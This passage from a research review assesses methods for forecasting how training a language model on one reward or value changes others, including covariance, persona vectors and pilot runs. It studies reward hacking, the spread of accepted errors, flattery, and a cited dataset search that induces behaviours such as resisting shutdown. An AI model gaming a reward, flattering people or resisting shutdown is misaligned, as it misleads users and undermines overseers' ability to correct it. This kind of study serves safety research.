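A tiny KL divergence still protects a watched value with a limited range. By the inequality used for the alignment tax, a divergence of 0.013 nats can change the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most about 8 percentage points. The heavy tail means that reward can rise without improvement, but it can't by itself cause a large loss of honesty when the divergence is small. The risk is greater with a larger KL allowance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a policy with a fixed allowance would gain more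 reward by making its errors more extreme than by giving better answers, leaving quality close to where it started.

Tail statistics are the natural test for heavy-tailed rewards, and the results for two open reward models were mostly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues had a chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards looked approximately normal. A smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also used an algorithm to search directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This doesn't rule out heavy tails, since no search could cover all possible sequences. Later reward models may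 also behave differently.

Light tails do not guarantee safety either, because a reward model's errors usually depend on the answer. In one of the paper's examples, quality is normally distributed. The reward equals quality except for answers within one standard deviation of the mean, where it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and the correlation between reward and quality is 0.52. Yet more than 99% of answers with a reward above 4 are middling ones with large positive errors. Strong selection on this reward would mostly find mediocre answers, although neither the covariance nor a plot of the rewards would look alarming. To detect the problem, the developer would have to check the quality of the highest-reward answers specifically.

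Repeated measurement can help with heavy tails too, if the developer tracks the median reward as well as the mean. When a few extreme answers produce most of the gain, the mean climbs while the median hardly moves. The covariance is then unreliable, since a single answer can determine its sign. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. This is usually harmless when the reward is only a rough score for quality, but it would be a mistake for a reward such as trading profit, where rare large losses matter.

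### When prompts share weights

The failures above can occur on a single prompt. Another arises from spillover between training prompts, the same effect that can damage abilities outside the training set.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula to describe it. When training moves the weights in small steps along the gradient of average reward, the logarithm of the probability of answer y to prompt x changes at the rate

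average over all prompts x′ of Cov(reward of y′, K).

The covariance runs over the policy's answers y′ to prompt x′. K, the *kernel*, is the inner product of the gradients of two log-probabilities, that of y on x and that of y′ on x′. It is positive if making y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. Measuring covariance within prompts captures only the term where x′ = x. The other terms are zero if every prompt has its own weights, but otherwise they can outweigh that term.

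Suppose a model often answers "07" to multiplication problems, and a faulty checker accepts this wrong answer on a share u of them. Let V be the pass rate, the share of all answers that the checker accepts. The answer "07" then has an advantage of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where it doesn't. If the model gives "07" equally often on every problem, and a change on one problem affects all the others equally, the combined push is proportional to

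u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V.

With a pass rate of 47.5%, an error that the checker accepts on a quarter of the problems gets a push of −0.225, while one that it accepts on three quarters gets +0.275. Both errors earn the same reward on any single problem where the checker accepts them, so no measurement within that problem could distinguish the one that will fade from the one that will spread. The acceptance rate an error needs in order to spread also rises as the pass rate improves, so an error can spread early in training and fade later.

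To test this, Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. With only 100 possible answers, the strings from "00" to "99", they could compute every probability exactly instead of sampling. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, and they varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The starting model was right 44% of the time, and on an average problem 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. The ideal reweighting formula would leave that 12.8% unchanged, because right and wrong answers that earn the same reward keep the same ratio. The table shows how it actually changed, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

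| Training method | Wrong answer accepted on one problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, a standard optimizer | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam with steps three times as large | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10.3 | +66.3 |
| Plain gradient steps | −7.7 | +86.7 |

Sharing weights therefore helped suppress isolated errors and spread common ones. Under the first setting, the result for the common error varied widely between runs, and the rise of 2.8 points is within the margin of error. The result is clear under the other three settings. But whether an error becomes more or less common also depends on the step size. With still larger Adam steps, even errors on a single problem became more common in every run.

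A control experiment supports shared weights as the cause. Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the same transformer and trained the copies separately with Adam. The number of problems that shared the error then made almost no difference. When the checker accepted the same error on every problem, 96% of the copies' answers were right by the end of training, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by 9 percentage points.

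The most troubling result for a forecaster came from plain gradient steps, where accuracy fell from 44% to zero when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. The reward's covariance with correctness can't be negative in this experiment, because the checker accepts every right answer. Within a problem, the covariance equals the share of right answers times the share of rejected answers. It would have been positive before training and stayed at zero or above while accuracy collapsed, so measuring it repeatedly wouldn't have revealed the problem. Tail statistics wouldn't have helped either, since every accepted answer gets a reward of exactly 1.

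A KL penalty contains the effect by pulling the policy back towards the original mix of accepted answers, but this also undoes the beneficial suppression of isolated errors. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, a strong penalty kept the share of accepted answers that were wrong at its starting level instead of letting it fall by 10.4 points. It also reduced final accuracy from 98% to 82%.

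Comparing answers across prompts would reveal the danger. Li and colleagues recommend checking whether the wrong answers that earn reward are ones the model also tends to give on other prompts. They tested two repairs to a checker that accepted one common error and one isolated error on each problem. One repair stopped it from accepting the common error, and the other stopped it from accepting the isolated ones, so both eliminated the same number of mistakes. After training with Adam, accuracy was 99% with the first repair and 91% with the second. With steps three times as large, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The checker's pass rate was at least 97% in every case, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed a problem.

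The simple threshold u − V is at best a rough guide. A more detailed version, which uses the measured probabilities and kernels for the shared error, matched the sign of the exact effect of other prompts in 93% of averages over problems, but for only 70% of individual problems. Other interactions between prompts were about as strong. The setting is also far from a chatbot, because Li and colleagues planted the errors deliberately and each error was the same string every time. A language model's errors are more likely to share a style, such as sounding certain when it is guessing, and Li and colleagues haven't tested whether the same mechanism determines which of those habits spread.

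## Do other methods forecast side effects better?

Reward covariance misses effects that spread from one prompt to another through shared weights, and a developer can't compute it when training uses fixed examples instead of a reward. Other methods work in those situations but leave out other things.

| Forecast | What a developer needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward covariance | Sampled answers, the trained reward, a score for each watched value | Effects between prompts, later changes in the policy |
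| Best-of-N | The same | Effects between prompts, answers too rare to sample |
| Deletion prices | The reward, and features that one can delete from an answer | Qualities such as length or honesty |
| Persona vectors and gradient directions | The model's activations, examples for and against each value | Flaws of the particular reward model |
| Reading the training data | The data, and a person or language model to read it | Effects with no visible cause in the text |
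| Short pilot run | A training run and tests of the result | Changes that come later in training |

Researchers have mostly tested each method on a different kind of training, so their results aren't on a common scale.

### Covariance and deletion prices

Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, testing covariance against a forecast based on what they call prices. The price of headers is the average drop in reward from deleting an answer's headers and keeping every other character. The forecast multiplies the changes in price by the covariances between the features. It accounted for 50% of the changes in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps, while the covariance with the change in reward accounted for 82%.

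Nearly all of the gap came from length, where prices accounted for 7% of the change and covariance for 84%. A reward model that gave more credit for headers could also give more to the long answers that contained them, and nobody can remove an answer's length and keep the rest of it. The order reversed in an analysis that left out length and used a single multiplier for four formatting features, where prices accounted for 69% and covariance for 38%. Wang and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and they attribute the result to one rare feature, lists of external resources.

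The researchers also applied the covariance forecast to 13 changes to the reward from an earlier project, such as length penalties and random checks by a stronger judge. Without a fitted multiplier, the forecast ranked the changes by their effect on rent with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. However, the researchers already knew the outcomes when they designed the calculation. For the score from the stronger models alone, which is closer to a watched value, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51.

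### Persona vectors and gradient directions

Each layer of a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers called *activations*. To build a *persona vector* for honesty, researchers collect answers that support honesty and answers that oppose it, average each group's activations, and subtract the second average from the first. If the vectors for warmth and flattery point in similar directions, training for warmth may also increase flattery. The method doesn't require a reward, so it could apply to cases like the warmth training described earlier.

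A *gradient direction* estimates which way training would push the model. To compute it, one takes pairs of supporting and opposing answers and calculates, for each pair, the small change in the activations that would reduce the DPO loss fastest. This loss falls when the supporting answer becomes more probable relative to the opposing one. The gradient direction is the average of these changes over the pairs.

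Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of these methods in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and answering without needless warnings. They trained four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, on one value at a time. For 49 of the values they had both 4,000 preference pairs for DPO and 5,000 synthetic examples for supervised fine-tuning. They then measured all 66 values in scenarios where two values lead to different actions.

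They measure a gain in a model's score for a value as the share of the distance to 1 that training closes, and a loss as the share of the original score that training removes. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is therefore an effect of +0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is an effect of −0.5. In the DPO runs on Qwen-3-8B, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33. The average side effect on other values, ignoring direction, was 0.18, more than half as large, and the worst was a loss of 0.79.

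Liu and colleagues forecast these effects by calculating the cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair of values. They had the untrained base model write the example answers, so the forecast used no information about the training data or the tests. The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05, so the descriptions barely predicted what training would do. Comparing example answers with an ordinary text-embedding model worked much better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as using activations.

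A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding which values to test first, but it leaves about 80% of the variation in the ranks unexplained. It also measures only order, so a method could rank every effect correctly without showing which values will fall. A positive similarity doesn't necessarily mean that a value will rise. When Liu and colleagues built the persona vectors from the actual DPO pairs, the forecast improved only slightly, and the forecast from gradient directions became worse.

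The vectors also predicted how often models trained on several values at once would return to those values after a violation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted an answer that violated the set into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors returned more often, with a rank correlation of 0.43. For similarity between descriptions, the rank correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

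Forecasts for real training datasets have had mixed results. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels averaged the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers in a DPO dataset and compared it with a vector for each value. The predicted ranking of value changes in Olmo-3-7B correlated at 0.741 with the actual ranking. In a longer study, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), they tried more models and datasets and called the overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Many values rose or fell together with the model's tendency to refuse, so a forecast that got refusal right could appear accurate on dozens of values. The activations did carry information that the text alone lacked. Training on buggy code lowered some safety-related values, and activations predicted the value changes moderately well, while text embeddings didn't.

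One of their failures shows how covariance could fail too. In a set of harmlessness comparisons, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the forecast was that the model would become safer. It became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than the ones the model already gave. A reward model trained on the same pairs would probably have given higher scores to the safer of the model's own answers, so the covariance would also have wrongly predicted that the model would become safer. That prediction might have been right if the developers had used the reward model for reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers.

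### Does A affect B as much as B affects A?

Covariance is the same whichever score comes first, so to first order and at the same β, training on approval changes honesty by as much as training on honesty changes approval. If the two runs instead have the same KL divergence, the changes are equal when each is measured in standard deviations of the score it affects. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so both methods must fail where side effects differ between the two directions.

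Liu and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a forecast loses by being symmetric. For each pair, they averaged the effect of A on B with the effect of B on A, then correlated these averages with the original effects. The correlation was 0.89, which is the ceiling for any symmetric forecast and would apply to first-order covariance on the same data.

The ceiling sounds high, but it is compatible with a lot of asymmetry. If the effects in the two directions have a correlation of c, the best symmetric forecast has a correlation of

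√((1 + c) / 2)

with the actual effects. Even if the two directions were unrelated, this would be 0.71, because the average of two numbers always resembles each of them. If rank correlations follow roughly the same formula, a ceiling of 0.89 means that c is about 0.58. Knowing how kindness training affects honesty would then be only a moderate guide to how honesty training affects kindness.

Some of the asymmetry could come from measuring each change as a share of the gap to a perfect score of 1. If honesty starts at 0.9 and kindness at 0.5, a rise of 0.05 closes half of the gap for honesty but only a tenth for kindness. A developer who knows the starting scores can convert a covariance forecast into these shares, and the converted forecast is no longer symmetric.

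Stronger pressure also makes the side effects asymmetric. In the Great Wall example at β = 0.2, honesty falls by 0.64 when training rewards approval, but approval falls by only 0.52 when training rewards honesty. At β = 1, honesty falls by 2.48 and approval by 1.12. The two side effects can even have opposite signs. With the corrections, evasions and flattery of the previous section, training for approval at β = 1 lowers the share of honest answers from 50% to 36%, while training for honesty raises approval from −0.20 to −0.11.

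Finally, the reward that training uses may differ from the score that measures the result. Wang and colleagues found that, early in training, extra reward for headers increased list markers by 0.27 standard deviations, while extra reward for list markers reduced headers by 0.12. Both effects had faded by step 200. Their reward model gave less reward for each feature when the other was already present, so the reward for list markers did not depend only on how many there were.

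### Side effects of steering

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without training by adding a direction, such as a persona vector, to its activations while it writes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three open models. They steered each model along about 50 directions, each of which reliably changed the behaviour it was meant to change, and had another language model score the results. In 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested, steering one behaviour had a significant side effect on the other.

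When steering towards each trait in a pair significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best measure of similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, did not usefully predict side effects on refusals.

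Ong and colleagues therefore represented the steered behaviour in each pair as a direction, and the affected behaviour as a linear probe that recognizes it in the activations of a later layer. They fitted a linear map on ordinary text to estimate how a change in the earlier layer carries over to the later one. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, this method got 68–78% of the signs right, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It needed at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model, whereas measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering predicted the size of an effect better, but that requires earlier measurements.

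These results don't carry over directly to reward training, which selects among answers the model already gives. In one comparison, a single pattern, roughly how elaborate or terse the answers were, accounted for about 64% of the variation in steering effects, while the main pattern in the scores of unsteered answers accounted for only 9–10%. Covariances between those scores would probably have predicted steering effects poorly.

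### Predicting side effects by reading the data

A developer can also read the training data, or have a language model read it, and guess how it will change the model being trained. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a difficult test for such guesses. They searched for sets of about 150 examples that look like ordinary training data but cause one of eight unwanted or odd behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or claiming to live in the nineteenth century, and produced 6,575 of these datasets. One contains everyday questions and answers, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

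For 64 of these datasets, machine learning researchers and a language model (a version of GPT-5.6) guessed which of the eight listed behaviours would result. Most datasets caused several of the behaviours, so the table gives two ways of scoring the guesses.

| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the data caused | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
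| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 | 86% | 57% |

The language model's 86% is partly an artefact, because when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause. It still identified the intended behaviour 57% of the time, far better than chance. Across the whole collection, three language models all missed the intended behaviour for 20% of the datasets.

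The search favoured datasets that language models misjudged, so these figures provide little evidence about accuracy on typical training data. The effects were often modest, and some didn't recur when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. But they were seldom limited to one model. Ye and colleagues had used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters for the search, and 72% of the datasets also caused the behaviour in all five other models they tried. The share was 53% for the datasets that all three language models had misjudged.

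Reward covariance can't be applied to this test as it stands, because the datasets come without a reward. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that can be used on such data. It turns the dataset into a direction in the untrained model's activations, adds that direction to the activations, and asks the model questions that would reveal the behaviour. Sun, Conmy and Engels point out that this requires knowing in advance which kind of behaviour to ask about.

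### Best-of-N as a forecast

A developer who has sampled and scored answers to estimate a covariance can use them to make a second forecast with almost no extra work. For each prompt, the developer picks the answer with the highest reward and compares its honesty with the average. With 16 answers per prompt, this approximates a policy about 1.8 nats from the base policy. Repeating the comparison with smaller groups drawn from the same 16 shows the effect of weaker optimization pressure.

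This forecast doesn't assume a linear relationship, so it can predict a reversal. In the example with corrections, evasions and flattery, the covariance is positive, so extrapolating from it would wrongly predict that honesty will keep rising. Best-of-2 raises the share of honest answers from 50% to 65%, but best-of-8 lowers it to 43% and best-of-16 to 19%.

Best-of-N is noisier than covariance because it counts only one answer per prompt. Suppose two normally distributed scores have a correlation of −0.1 on every prompt, and the developer has 16 answers to each of 200 prompts. The covariance will typically be more than five standard errors below zero, while the loss under best-of-16 will be only about 2.6 standard errors from zero. Covariance is therefore better for detecting a weak conflict, and best-of-N is better for checking whether the conflict changes under stronger selection.

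Each further nat of selection multiplies the number of answers best-of-N needs by about 2.7, so imitating a policy at 5 nats takes about 400 answers per prompt. A value can fall under best-of-N and still rise in reinforcement learning, as the mimicry example in the section on sycophancy showed, because in reinforcement learning other prompts and the optimizer also affect the outcome.

### Pilot runs, short or small

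A short pilot run includes all of those influences. A developer trains for a few dozen steps with the real reward and optimizer, then tests any value on any prompt, including prompts that test abilities the training prompts never exercise. The 54 main runs by Wang and colleagues took about 770 GPU-hours, or 14 per run of 200 steps, so a pilot of 30 steps would take about 2. That is little compute for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, but larger models need more. Every new reward or set of weights also requires another pilot, whereas a covariance only needs new scores for the same answers.

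A pilot run can also be too short. In those runs, the ranking of the six altered reward models by rent at step 25 had a correlation of −0.77 with their ranking at step 200, so a pilot that ended at step 25 would have failed, as the covariance did. It would have been right about the three ordinary upgrades.

Fully training a smaller model may be the better pilot. Liu and colleagues measured side effects in 7–8 billion parameter models and in 30–32 billion parameter models of the same family, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between the two sizes, about twice as high as for the best forecast from activations. The correlations may be high partly because some values change easily whatever the training, but that still helps a developer forecast side effects. The smaller model has to be trained with the same method as the larger one, because the correlations between DPO and supervised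 fine-tuning were only 0.58 to 0.69. Nobody has shown that the side effects of reinforcement learning carry over between sizes equally well.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have tested reward covariance on the same benchmark as persona vectors or gradient directions. Wang and colleagues compared it only with prices, and Liu and colleagues did not include it among their five methods. The 82% from one study and the 0.45 from the other aren't comparable. The 82% is for headers, list markers and length under reinforcement learning, with multipliers fitted to the results. The 0.45 is for 66 broad values under DPO and supervised fine-tuning, with nothing fitted.

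A first test would need no new training. Researchers could sample eight answers to each of 500 prompts from the models that Liu and colleagues started from, have a judge score each answer for all 66 values, and compute the covariances. This would take about 264,000 scores per model. They could then check how well the covariances predict the ranking of the side effects already measured. A poor result would be hard to interpret because DPO used answers from other models and the tests used different prompts.

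A fairer test would train each model by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score for one value as the reward. It would then measure the other values on new answers to the training prompts and in the conflict scenarios. Covariance is most likely to forecast well on the training prompts, where selection acts directly. Persona vectors may do better in the conflict scenarios, where changes have to spread through shared weights. The researchers should record the sign and size of every forecast as well as the ranking, and include best-of-N and a short pilot. They could also check whether persona vectors predict the errors in the covariance forecasts. If so, a developer would do better to use both methods.
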